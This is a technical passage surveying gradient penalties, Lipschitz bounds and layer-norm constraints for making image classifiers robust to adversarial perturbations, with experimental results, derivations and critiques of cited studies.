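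The choice of activation function made a much bigger difference than penalty strength. GELU and SiLU are close to ReLU for large positive or negative inputs, but they are smooth at zero, where ReLU has a kink. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input, and SiLU by the logistic function of the input.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned the modified networks for three epochs and gave the ReLU version the same fine-tuning. They then trained each version for 50 epochs, either with adversarial training or with the gradient penalty, weighted equally with the loss. They kept the batch normalisation statistics fixed throughout to isolate the effect of the activation function. They tested robustness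 with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation function | Clean accuracy, penalty | Robust accuracy, penalty | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. The penalised GELU network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of its adversarially trained counterpart, the same proportion as for Swin-B.

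Their explanation is that gradient descent has to differentiate the penalty, but a ReLU network's input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, so it isn't differentiable there. A first-order prediction of how a weight update will change the penalty can therefore be wrong, and the update may not lower the penalty.

In a deep ReLU network, the penalty can shrink the weights, but its derivative ignores the effect of switching units on or off. For example, a single unit with output φ(x + b), where φ is the activation function and b is a bias, has slope φ′(x + b) with respect to x. With ReLU and x = 0, the slope is 1 for b = 0.005 and 0 for b = −0.005, so a small change in b removes it. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero at both values, so gradient descent on the penalty does not change b. With GELU, the slope at x = 0 and b = 0 is 0.5 and rises by about 0.80 per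 unit of b, so gradient descent on the penalty lowers b.

This can't be the whole explanation, because other ReLU networks have trained well with derivative penalties. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks all used ReLU, and the best reached 41.3% at 8/255. Using finite differences may have helped. Suppose b = −0.005 in the single unit above, and the rest of the network makes the step of h = 0.01 go towards larger x. The unit switches on halfway along the step, so its measured slope is 0.5. That value depends on b, so gradient descent can now lower it by changing b.

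The squared penalty put less pressure on images whose gradients were already small. With λ = 1 and 3,072 inputs, the penalty is ‖g‖₁²/3,072, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and its slope in ‖g‖₁ is 2‖g‖₁/3,072. To first order, an attack of size 8/255 raises the loss by 0.031 per unit of ‖g‖₁. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, the penalty's slope reaches 0.031 only when ‖g‖₁ is about 48. The ImageNet penalty used the unsquared norm, so its pressure was the same at every norm. ReLU networks may tolerate a penalty that weakens as they become smoother.

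Exact derivatives have worked with ReLU too. Martnishn and Anderson trained small networks on MNIST and penalised the derivatives of each layer's output with respect to the network's input. In their largest ReLU network, the 99th percentile of the input-gradient norm fell from 3.63 to 1.68, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.2%. MNIST is a much easier task than ImageNet. On Yelp reviews, their penalised ReLU network reached 59.0% accuracy, against 70.2% for a penalised network with polynomial activation functions. The polynomial functions may have suited that task better, so the result doesn't show that the penalty harmed the ReLU network.

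The CIFAR-10 experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could be another counterexample. The standard version of its 18-layer network uses ReLU, but they do not state which activation function they used.

The ReLU ResNet-50 collapsed under one exact penalty, at one strength and with one training recipe, so its collapse doesn't show that kinks prevent gradient penalties from working. Training the same network with finite differences, and with exact penalties at several lower strengths, would help separate the possible causes. For a new network, GELU or SiLU is the safer choice, since neither lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points in the adversarial runs. Replacing ReLU in an existing network requires fine-tuning before the penalty can start.

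### Behaviour away from the clean images

The penalised Swin-B and the adversarially trained one had similar gradients and curvature at the test images, but these differed along the path of an attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar difference with random perturbations.

The researchers drew two random perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel and chose a random point on the line between the two perturbed images. If the loss were linear, its value at that point would be the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two ends. The average squared error of this linear estimate was 0.0036 for the ordinary network, 0.000019 for the penalised one and 0.000008 for the adversarially trained one. The penalty made the loss far more linear, but the error was still more than twice that of the adversarially trained network. The researchers suggest that the penalised network may have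 overfitted to the clean images.

Evaluating the penalty at perturbed images is an obvious remedy, and they tried two versions. Fine-tuning for ten epochs with the penalty at images with Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. In the other version, they started from the adversarially trained network and applied the penalty at adversarial examples for one epoch. This raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the second network's robustness also came from the earlier adversarial training, so its result doesn't show that penalising gradients at adversarial examples could replace that training.

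The adversarially trained network usually had a large loss gradient on clean images that it misclassified, while the most robust penalised network often had a small one. The factor p − e in the input gradient can't be close to zero when the prediction is wrong, so a small gradient on such an image means that the scores respond weakly in the direction that matters for the loss. The penalty favours small gradients on every training image, whether or not the network classifies it correctly, so some of the smoothness it produces is on images where the prediction is already wrong and smoothness can't add any robust accuracy.

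### Gradients that follow the edges of the image

Penalised networks also respond to different parts of an image. An ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise when plotted, while a penalised or adversarially trained network's resembles the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing gradients with the image's edges. They defined edge strength at each pixel as the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness around it. For each of 10,000 images, they correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of the gradient's size at the same pixel.

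The average correlation, calculated with the gradient of the correct class's score, was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained one. The loss gradient gave almost the same values. The ordinary network was most sensitive in flat parts of the image, such as a plain background. Both robust networks were most sensitive along edges, although only one had trained on adversarial examples.

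Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with edges to test whether this pattern could itself produce robustness. They added a loss based on the cosine similarity between the gradient of one class's score and the map of edge strength. For each image, they drew the class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probability. The loss does not directly reward small gradients, because cosine similarity depends only on direction and multiplying all the scores by ten would leave it unchanged.

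After 128 epochs, the network had a clean accuracy of 76.8% and a robust accuracy of 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. That robust accuracy is 62% of what adversarial training achieved, while ordinary training achieved 0%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that resemblance to the image directly causes robustness.

That conclusion is too broad, because two variants failed. In one, they aligned the saliency map, which takes the largest absolute gradient across the colour channels at each pixel. The map came to resemble the edges, but the network didn't become robust. Taking the absolute value had let the gradient keep switching sign between neighbouring pixels. Sensitivity in the right places was therefore not enough for robustness. The successful version compared the signed gradient with a map that is never negative, which discouraged sign switching, and its gradients were smooth. In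 the other failed variant, they tried to align the loss gradient, but the similarity was still zero after 27 epochs.

The edge-trained network may also be robust partly because its gradients shrank, since the loss ignores their size and so doesn't prevent this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report its gradient norm. Comparing its score gradients with its margins would show how much of the robustness came from lower sensitivity. For now, edge alignment is more useful for understanding robust networks than for training them, because the plain gradient penalty produced robust accuracy 16.6 points higher in fewer epochs.

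The adversarially trained network also had many more nearly zero gradient entries than the penalised one, almost all of them in the green colour channel. Doubling the penalty on green to imitate this property lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 51.4% and clean accuracy from 77.7% to 77.4%.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that when an attack changed a penalised digit classifier's prediction from 0 or 1 to another digit, the perturbation often made the image look like that digit. In a small study, people rated these mistakes as more reasonable than those of other networks. An attack with no size limit can change an image so much that its original label no longer applies. Counting every changed prediction as a failure would then understate the penalised network's robustness.

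### Penalties proposed in 2025 and 2026

Newer penalties mostly measure sensitivity in a different norm or at a different layer. Their results are harder to compare with the ImageNet results because the tests used weaker attacks, easier tasks or random noise.

Tsyganov and colleagues tested their penalty on the largest column norm of the Jacobian with a wide residual network. They trained three networks per method on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Under a two-step PGD attack of size 2/255, average accuracies were:

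| Penalty | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Largest column norm | 14.5% | 23.4% |

The gains over no penalty are about three points on both datasets, which is more than the reported variation between runs. But a network trained without any defence still kept 20.2% accuracy on TinyImageNet, which suggests that two attack steps are too few. AutoAttack could lower all these figures and might change their order.

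The penalties were probably also weak. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 75.5% without a penalty and 75.7% with either the Frobenius or the spectral penalty. On TinyImageNet, robust accuracy with the spectral penalty was 20.0%, no better than without a penalty. By contrast, Roth and colleagues had found that a spectral penalty made networks about as robust as adversarial training did at the same clean accuracy. Tsyganov and colleagues' ranking may therefore hold only for weak penalties, which mainly help clean accuracy.

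Johnson and Rim's Householder penalty was evaluated with a stronger test, AutoAttack, but only on MNIST, so the result is little evidence of how the method would compare with a gradient penalty on ImageNet.

Another group of penalties looks at each layer separately. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, tested a penalty that adds up, over every unit i in every layer,

φ′(zᵢ)² · ‖Wᵢ‖₂²

and divides by the number of layers. Here zᵢ is the unit's input before the activation function φ, and Wᵢ is its row of weights. For one layer, the sum equals the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's own Jacobian. Computing it needs only a forward pass, so training avoids double backpropagation. With ReLU, φ′ is 1 for active units and 0 for the others, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay restricted to the active units.

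Martnishn ran 960 experiments on small fully connected networks, covering four activation functions, six training methods, eight datasets and five random seeds. The layer-wise penalty had the highest average accuracy, 76.70%, compared with 76.27% for no regularisation and 76.36% for an input-gradient penalty. Its advantage over dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was not statistically significant. On the noisy or difficult datasets, the layer-wise penalty averaged 75.19%, against 74.42% for no regularisation.

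None of these runs included an adversarial attack. One of the noisy datasets was MNIST with 40% of its training images mislabelled, which tests whether a network can ignore bad labels rather than whether it resists changes to the input. Another consisted of heart recordings with strong Gaussian noise added. Martnishn warns against applying the findings to adversarial perturbations without further tests. The findings support using the penalty for slightly better accuracy on small datasets, where its advantage was largest.

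The layer-wise penalty of Martnishn and Anderson differs from this one because it accumulates derivatives from the network's input up to each layer. They compared it with training without a penalty in 24 matched pairs of MNIST networks, and the 99th percentile of the input-gradient norm was lower in every pair. Their results for the largest ReLU network show that the rest of the distribution can move the other way. They also include spectral normalisation, which limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix:

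| Method | Clean accuracy | Mean gradient norm | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.0% | 0.102 | 0.172 | 3.63 |
| Layer-wise penalty | 97.2% | 0.082 | 0.496 | 1.68 |
| Spectral normalisation | 95.9% | 0.082 | 0.414 | 0.66 |

The penalty halved the 99th percentile of the loss gradient's size but nearly tripled the 95th. A likely reason is that a smoother network has smaller margins and stays less certain, which leaves moderate gradients on more images. An ordinary network is almost certain about most digits, so its loss gradient nearly vanishes on them.

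These measurements are of gradients rather than accuracy under attack, so they don't show which of the three networks was the most robust. Spectral normalisation reduced the steepest gradients much further than the penalty did, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 0.7 for the penalty.

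## Penalising the product of layer norms or limiting each layer

When a gradient penalty removes the slope at some inputs, the slope can reappear between them. In *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (2022), Liu, Williams and colleagues trained a network to turn the outline of a cat into a circle as one input, t, goes from 0 to 1, and penalised the slope with respect to t at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3. The slope disappeared at those two values, but the shape changed abruptly between t = 0 and t = 1/3. Controlling the weight matrices avoids this problem because the same weights apply to every input. An engineer can control each layer's norm separately or only the product of the norms. For a plain ReLU network, this choice affects training but not which functions the network can represent.

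### Deriving the product bound

Take two inputs that differ by δ. The first layer multiplies both by its weight matrix W₁ and adds the same bias to each, so the difference becomes W₁δ, whose length is at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖. ReLU can't lengthen the difference, because its Lipschitz constant is 1. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so for L layers

‖change in the scores‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖δ‖

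If an activation function's slope exceeds 1 anywhere, each layer that uses it multiplies the bound by the function's steepest slope. For GELU that slope is about 1.13, so ten GELU layers multiply the bound by about 3.4.

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) extends the bound to other common layers. A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch of layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the branch's bound. Capping each branch at 1 gives each block a bound of 2, so a residual network isn't guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. With 16 such blocks, the bound is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each feature by a fixed number, so the product must also include the largest of these numbers.

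### Why the bound is too large

The bound is exact only if some input change gets the maximum stretch at every layer. Two small networks show how this can fail.

In the first, W₁ = diag(3, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 3), where diag lists the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Each matrix has norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But W₂ halves the direction that W₁ triples and triples the direction that W₁ halves, so the network never stretches an input change by more than 1.5.

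The second network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are a column and a row, both with entries 1 and −1 and norm √2, which gives a product bound of 2. The column and row point in the same direction, so the bound is too large only because it treats both hidden units as active at once, when one is always off.

Errors of this kind multiply with depth. If the bound overestimates the stretch by 10% at each of 50 layers, the product is 117 times too large. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the product bound for a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest Jacobian norm on a sample of 200,000 images. Spread evenly over 50 layers, that gap is a factor of about 6.3 per layer.

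The true constant lies between those two figures, because a sample can miss the steepest point. Khromov and Singh also trained a small classifier with only two inputs, which let them evaluate the Jacobian at a million points covering the input region. The largest norm was 144.2, compared with 135.8 at the training points and a product bound of 389.1. In this network, the steepest slopes were near the decision boundary, where training points also lay.

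The product bound can also be a poor guide to how sensitivity changes during training. In a fully connected network with 256 units per layer, the bound grew 66-fold and the largest Jacobian norm 63-fold. With 65,536 units per layer, the bound grew 10-fold while the largest norm grew 40-fold.

### A tighter bound around one input

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute an upper bound that holds within a ball around a chosen input. Their method goes through the network layer by layer and finds the range of values each unit can receive from inputs in the ball. A ReLU unit whose input stays positive has a slope of exactly 1 throughout the ball, and one whose input stays negative has a slope of 0. The method also passes a matrix from each layer to the next, which records how strongly the earlier layers can stretch each direction. Together, the ranges and the matrix reduce both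 causes of looseness.

For a random five-layer network, the product of layer norms gave a bound of 67.0, while the local bound was 12.2 for a ball of radius 5 and 1.6 for radius 0.2. At radius 1/625, the local bound was 0.235, which matched the Jacobian norm at the centre to three decimal places, and no valid bound can be lower than that norm.

For a network trained on MNIST with a Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian, the product bound was 236.4. The local bound around each of 20 sampled inputs was about 60 within radius 1/2 and averaged 7.4 within radius 1/256. A smaller ball gives a smaller bound, but the certificate cannot extend past the edge of the ball. By choosing the best radius for each input, Xu and Sivaranjani obtained an average certified radius of 0.0122, against 0.0020 from the product bound, a 6.14-fold improvement.

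Even the average certified radius of 0.0122 probably greatly understates the network's robustness. Under a 40-step ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, the network failed on only 4.25% of the test images, so most images appear to withstand perturbations about 40 times larger than the average certificate covers.

The same measurements show how quickly the effect of a gradient penalty weakens with distance from the data. The ordinary network's local bound was 2.4 times the penalised network's within radius 1/256, but only 1.3 times within radius 1/2. Part of this weakening may arise because the bounds get looser as the radius grows.

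### Estimating a layer's norm by power iteration

Every method that controls spectral norms needs to compute them often. Power iteration, the power method described earlier for the Jacobian, works for a weight matrix too. For W = diag(3, 1), whose norm is 3, a start at x = (1, 1) gives these values if the vector isn't rescaled between rounds:

| Rounds completed | Vector x | Estimate ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|
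| 0 | (1, 1) | √5 = 2.236 |
| 1 | (9, 1) | 2.984 |
| 2 | (81, 1) | 2.9998 |

As with the Jacobian, the estimates approach the norm from below. This is harmless in a penalty, but a cap that relies on a low estimate leaves the norm above the limit. For example, dividing this matrix by the initial estimate of 2.236 to bring its norm down to 1 gives a matrix with norm 1.34.

A program can save time by keeping x from one training step to the next, because the weights change only slightly in between. Gouk and colleagues ran one round per step, and when they later computed the norms to convergence, some layers were slightly above their cap of 4. Anyone who wants a certificate should therefore recompute the norms to convergence after training. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ operator norms avoid this problem because they can be computed exactly, as the largest absolute column sum and row sum respectively. Gouk and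 colleagues recommend them when the bound has to be guaranteed.

The norms of convolutional layers are often computed incorrectly. A convolution is multiplication by a large matrix W that the program never builds, so power iteration has to use the convolution to multiply by W and the transposed convolution to multiply by Wᵀ. Gouk and colleagues point out that earlier work instead reshaped the filter weights into a small matrix and took its norm. For a one-dimensional filter with weights (1, 1, 1), the reshaped matrix has norm √3, or about 1.73, but the convolution triples a constant signal, so its true norm is 3.

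### Penalties and projections

Yoshida and Miyato proposed a penalty on each layer's spectral norm in 2017. As Liu and colleagues write it, training minimises

ℓ + λ · (‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²)

where ℓ is the training loss. The derivative of ‖W‖² is 2σuvᵀ, where σ is the largest singular value and u and v are its singular vectors. For diag(3, 1) this is diag(6, 0), so the penalty shrinks the 3 and leaves the 1 alone. Ordinary weight decay would shrink both.

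Gouk and colleagues impose a cap instead. After each ordinary update, they replace every weight matrix by

W / max(1, ‖W‖/c)

where c is the cap. A matrix with norm at most c stays as it is. With c = 2, diag(3, 1) becomes diag(2, 0.67). This projection scales the whole matrix, so it also weakens the second direction, which was already within the cap. Replacing only the singular values above the cap would give diag(2, 1), but it requires a full singular value decomposition.

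The Parseval penalty, which takes its name from the Parseval networks of Cissé and colleagues (2017), pulls each matrix towards one that preserves length. A standard way to write such a penalty is

λ · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² = λ · Σᵢ (σᵢ² − 1)²

where I is the identity matrix and σᵢ are the singular values of W, for a matrix with at least as many rows as columns. For a wider matrix, WWᵀ takes the place of WᵀW. This penalty raises singular values below 1 as well as lowering those above it. For diag(3, 0.5), it lowers the 3 and raises the 0.5, while a spectral-norm penalty affects only the 3. It is therefore more restrictive than a cap of 1, which also allows a layer to suppress some directions. Some constrained networks satisfy this condition exactly at every layer.

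A penalty on the product has the form

ℓ + λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖

The derivative of the product penalty with respect to one layer's norm is the product of all the other norms. If two layers have norms 4 and 0.25, the derivative is 0.25 for the first and 4 for the second, so the penalty shrinks the smaller norm faster. Penalising the sum of squared norms shrinks the larger one faster. The strength of the product penalty also depends heavily on depth. With ten layers, the derivative for each layer is 512 if every norm is 2 and about 0.002 if every norm is 0.5.

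Liu and colleagues found a version of the product penalty that trained more reliably. They give each layer a learnable cap, rescale any row of weights whose absolute values sum to more than the cap, and penalise the product of the caps. Penalising the product of the matrix norms directly worked equally well in narrow networks but was slower in wide ones. They suspect this is because their chosen norm, the ℓ∞ operator norm, depends on only one row at a time. Penalising the logarithm of the product worked badly because the logarithm has no lower limit. In one network, a layer's cap was still falling after a week of training.

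### Measured effects

Gouk and colleagues measured accuracy on clean, unseen data, not robustness. On CIFAR-100, capping the spectral norms of a 19-layer convolutional network raised accuracy from 56.1% to 57.5%. When the network also used batch normalisation, the cap raised accuracy from 64.2% to 70.2%. Capping typically added a few per cent to training time.

Yoshida and Miyato's penalty gave 56.2% on the same network without batch normalisation, and it was usually slightly worse than the cap on the other image datasets. The penalty used the inaccurate norm for convolutions, so these results don't show that caps are better than penalties.

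A cap on each layer's norm that works well for accuracy can leave the bound on the whole network too large to be useful for certification. Gouk and colleagues chose a cap of 4 for their 19-layer network on CIFAR-10, so the product of the layer norms can reach 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion.

Liu and colleagues did measure sensitivity, in networks trained to encode MNIST digits as short lists of numbers and reconstruct the digits' shapes. Their product penalty reduced the largest squared Jacobian norm on the training data from 23.7 to 9.4, while the average fell only from 1.021 to 1.009. Ordinary weight decay reduced the largest value only to 21.2. When they attacked the encoded digits with the sign step, the average output error was 0.03 with the penalty and 0.06 without it. They used only this one-step attack, and the task was reconstruction, so the result is weak evidence of how robust a classifier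 would be.

### Couellan's argument for coupling the layers

Couellan (2019), in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*, argues that limiting each layer's norm separately sacrifices expressivity unnecessarily. A penalty on the product of the norms couples the layers, since one layer's norm can be large without raising the product if another's is small. Separate caps don't allow this trade-off.

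Couellan illustrates the point with a network that has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its two weights are w₁ and w₂, and its product bound is |w₁|·|w₂|. Capping each weight's absolute value at 1 restricts the pair to a square with corners at (±1, ±1). Capping the product at 1 allows this square and four arms that extend indefinitely along the axes. For example, the pair (4, 0.25) satisfies the cap on the product but not the separate caps. Couellan expects the difference between the two regions to grow with the number of weights, and suggests that the larger region lets the network fit more complex functions.

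Couellan acknowledges that the product is harder to minimise because it isn't convex. The pairs (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both have a product of 1, but their midpoint has a product of about 4.5. Projecting the weights to satisfy a cap on the product is also difficult, which is one reason engineers usually cap each layer separately.

### The Boston housing experiment

Couellan tested the idea on the Boston housing data, a small dataset for predicting house prices. The networks had three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. Couellan trained each for 200 epochs on four fifths of the data, without added noise, and chose the penalty strength by grid search. The experiment compared no regularisation, a spectral-norm penalty on each layer, a penalty on the product, and a max-norm limit of 10 on the weights of each layer.

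At test time, Couellan added noise to each input feature, drawn uniformly between zero and η times the feature's range, with η equal to 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Because this noise is never negative, it shifts each feature upwards, by 30% of its range on average at η = 0.6. The test therefore partly measures the response to a systematic shift.

The product penalty gave the lowest test error at every noise level. At η = 0.6, the network reached a low error in half as many epochs as the one with separate penalties. The network with separate penalties came second, followed by the max-norm network and then the unregularised one. Couellan shows the errors only as curves, without figures, and reports these norms for the trained networks:

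| Training | ‖W₁‖ | ‖W₂‖ | ‖W₃‖ | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.83 | 1.95 | 1.83 | 10.0 |
| Penalty on each layer | 2.51 | 1.63 | 3.32 | 13.5 |
| Penalty on the product | 3.46 | 1.79 | 1.98 | 12.3 |
| Max-norm limit | 2.38 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 7.7 |

The networks trained with either spectral penalty ended with a larger product bound than the network trained without a penalty. This couldn't happen if training had found the weights that minimise each objective. Suppose one network minimises the loss alone and another minimises the loss plus λ times a penalty. The second network's loss is at least as high as the first's, so its penalty must be no larger, or the first network would have the lower total. Either training stopped short of the minimum, or the table is incomplete. A network with three hidden layers and an output layer has four weight matrices, but the table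 lists only three, so the printed figures may not bound the whole network.

The max-norm row suggests how much the bound varies by chance. Neither the size of a single weight nor the length of a unit's vector of incoming weights can exceed the spectral norm of the weight matrix. All the listed norms are below 4, so a limit of 10 had no effect on these layers at the end of training and probably never did. The first and last rows therefore describe two networks trained in nearly the same way, yet their bounds are 10.0 and 7.7. Couellan reports no repeated runs, and the differences between the other rows are of similar size.

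The product penalty also gave the lowest training error. Adding a penalty cannot lower the smallest achievable training loss, so this advantage must come from easier or faster training. That could also explain the lower test error, with and without noise. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a smaller bound produced the robustness, and the network with the smallest bound was less robust than both spectrally penalised networks. The experiment also used only one small dataset and random noise, with no adversarial attack.

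### Separate caps allow the same functions in a ReLU network

Couellan's two regions contain different weights but the same functions, as the following derivation shows. It uses the fact, which Gouk and colleagues mention when they discuss dropout, that multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

Take a network with two layers of weights and biases,

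f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and any number c > 0. Multiply W₁ and b₁ by c and divide W₂ by c. The hidden units then give c times their old output, the second layer divides by c, and f(x) is unchanged for every x. The norms become c‖W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖/c, and their product stays the same.

**Claim.** With unrestricted biases, networks with ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ ≤ P represent exactly the same functions as networks with ‖W₁‖ ≤ √P and ‖W₂‖ ≤ √P.

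**Proof.** Any network that satisfies the separate caps also satisfies the cap on the product. For the other direction, take a network with ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ ≤ P.

- If both norms are positive, choose c = √(‖W₂‖/‖W₁‖). Both norms become √(‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖), which is at most √P, and the function is unchanged.
- If either norm is zero, f is constant. Setting both matrices to zero and b₂ to that constant gives the same function within the caps. ∎

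In Couellan's example, the pair (4, 0.25) with a hidden bias b computes 0.25·ReLU(4x + b), which equals ReLU(x + b/4). The pair (1, 1) computes the same function with a hidden bias of b/4. The four arms outside the square therefore contain only functions that are already available inside it.

The argument extends to L layers. We can scale each matrix so that its norm equals the L-th root of the product of the norms, and multiply each bias by the combined scaling of its own layer and all earlier layers. The output stays the same because the scaling factors multiply to 1. Capping each layer's norm at P^(1/L) therefore allows the same functions as capping the product at P. For P = 8, the cap per layer is 2 with three layers and 1.042 with 50.

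The caps don't have to be equal. With two layers and caps p and q, a suitable c exists whenever ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ ≤ pq, so only the product of the caps matters. Gouk and colleagues suspect that using the same cap for every layer is inappropriate and suggest tuning each layer's cap separately. In a plain ReLU network, tuning the caps separately can change which functions are available only by changing the product of the caps.

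The same reasoning applies to penalties. For a fixed function whose L layer norms have product P, rescaling can make all the norms equal, which minimises the sum of their squares at L·P^(2/L), or 2P with two layers. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on this sum is therefore another form of penalty on the product.

This also explains why their λ needs retuning when the depth changes, as Liu and colleagues observed. At P = 100, the derivative of L·P^(2/L) with respect to P is 0.126 for five layers and 0.050 for ten, so the same λ penalises a small increase in the product only 40% as strongly in the deeper network.

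### Where the choice still matters

Two sets of weights that compute the same function can train differently. When the hidden unit in the two-weight network is active, the slope is s = w₁w₂. A small step of plain gradient descent changes s in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 16.06 for (4, 0.25) and 2 for (1, 1), so the same learning rate changes the slope eight times as fast in the unbalanced network. With Adam, the optimiser that Couellan used, the ratio is only about 4.25 to 2, because Adam takes steps of roughly similar size for every weight. Effects like this could make a network train faster with Couellan's product penalty without letting it represent any new functions.

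Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the form of the constraint affects training. They tried keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz, multiplying the last layer by a learnable number k, and penalising k. With ordinary norm caps and ReLU, this allows the same functions as penalising the product, but they struggled to find a good solution even for a simple two-dimensional shape. The comparison is imperfect because the design they adapted makes the weight matrices preserve length, which is stricter than capping their norms.

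The rescaling argument fails for other activation functions. For example, the function 0.25·tanh(4x) has two weights whose product is 1, but a network with one tanh hidden unit and both weights capped at 1 can't reproduce it. To match the slope of 1 at x = 0, both weights must have size 1, and the output then ranges from −1 to 1 instead of from −0.25 to 0.25. Couellan is right in this case that separate caps exclude functions that a cap on the product allows. The argument also fails for GELU and SiLU, the safer choices for gradient penalties. Liu and colleagues report that, for this reason, their version with the single multiplier k did even worse with such activation functions.

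In residual networks, scale can be moved between the layers of one branch but not between blocks, because the skip connection carries the block's input past the branch unscaled. Separate caps on the blocks can therefore be more restrictive than one cap on the whole bound, so it may be worth tuning each block's cap individually.

For most engineers, the size of the total bound matters more than how it is split across the layers. With a cap, they have to choose the total before training, and Liu and colleagues found that the same constant was high enough for one pair of shapes but too low for another. Their penalty led to a suitable bound for each pair with the same λ, but engineers learn that bound only after training.

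If the product of the layer norms is kept too small, the network fits poorly, however that product is divided among the layers. Gouk and colleagues trained networks on a sine wave with a small, fast ripple added. With every layer's norm capped at 1, the networks couldn't even follow the sine wave, although its slope never exceeds 1. They attribute this to the optimisation, but norm limits also exclude some functions, such as the absolute value. A penalty or cap that held the product to the same total would exclude them too.

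## What layer-by-layer limits prevent a network from representing

A network with capped layer norms can fail to fit a function for three reasons. The function may be steeper than the total limit allows, in which case only a larger limit helps. The function may be within the total limit, but no network of that design can compute it under the caps, so the design has to change. Or a suitable network may exist but training doesn't find it, often because gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers.

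A network cannot represent a function steeper than its limit, whichever method enforces the limit, because the limit is meant to exclude such functions. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, give the example of x², which no 1-Lipschitz network can approximate arbitrarily well. Its slope is 2x, so even between −1 and 1 it needs a limit of 2. Whether classifiers need steep functions is a separate question. The absolute value |x| can be used to tell the other two causes apart, because its slope never exceeds 1 and a perfect 1-Lipschitz method would represent it.

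### The absolute value with ReLU

The usual way to build the absolute value function is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, and the second is a row with two entries of 1. Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2, although the true constant is 1. To meet a total limit of 1, we have to halve the output, which gives |x|/2. Splitting the limit differently between the layers doesn't improve this construction, because rescaling can already move norm freely between ReLU layers.

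The lost factor of two halves the certified radius. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of a single score, |x| − 1, to decide whether |x| is greater than 1. At x = 3 the score is 2, which is also the distance to the decision boundary. With one score, the certified radius is the score's size divided by the Lipschitz bound. The halved network has a score of 1 and a bound of 1, so it certifies a radius of 1. Raising the limit on the bound to 2 doesn't help, because the score and the bound both double.

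For ℓ∞ limits, no other ReLU network does better, whatever its depth or width. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* proves this with a quantity called intrinsic variability. For a function of one variable, it is the total change in the slope plus the absolute slopes at the far left and far right. The proof has three steps:

- A straight line with slope w has variability 2|w|, because its slope never changes.
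- Applying ReLU never increases the variability. For example, x has variability 2, and so does ReLU(x), whose slope changes by 1 and ends at 0 on the left and 1 on the right.
- A weighted sum of functions has at most the sum of their variabilities, each multiplied by the size of its weight. The ℓ∞ norm of a matrix is its largest absolute row sum, so a layer multiplies the variability by at most its norm.

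If the ℓ∞ norms of a ReLU network's weight matrices have product k, the network's variability along any line in the input space is at most 2k, provided no coordinate changes faster than the position along the line. Variability is the total change in slope plus the size of the slope at each end. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so its variability is 4, and a network that represents it must have k of at least 2.

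Functions that turn more often need even larger bounds. A zigzag with n kinks and slopes of ±s has variability s(2n + 2), so under a total limit of 1 its slope can be at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1 with nine kinks. Following sin x for one full period requires a bound of at least 3, and ten periods require at least 21. With ℓ∞ caps, this alone could explain why Gouk and colleagues' capped networks failed to fit a sine wave.

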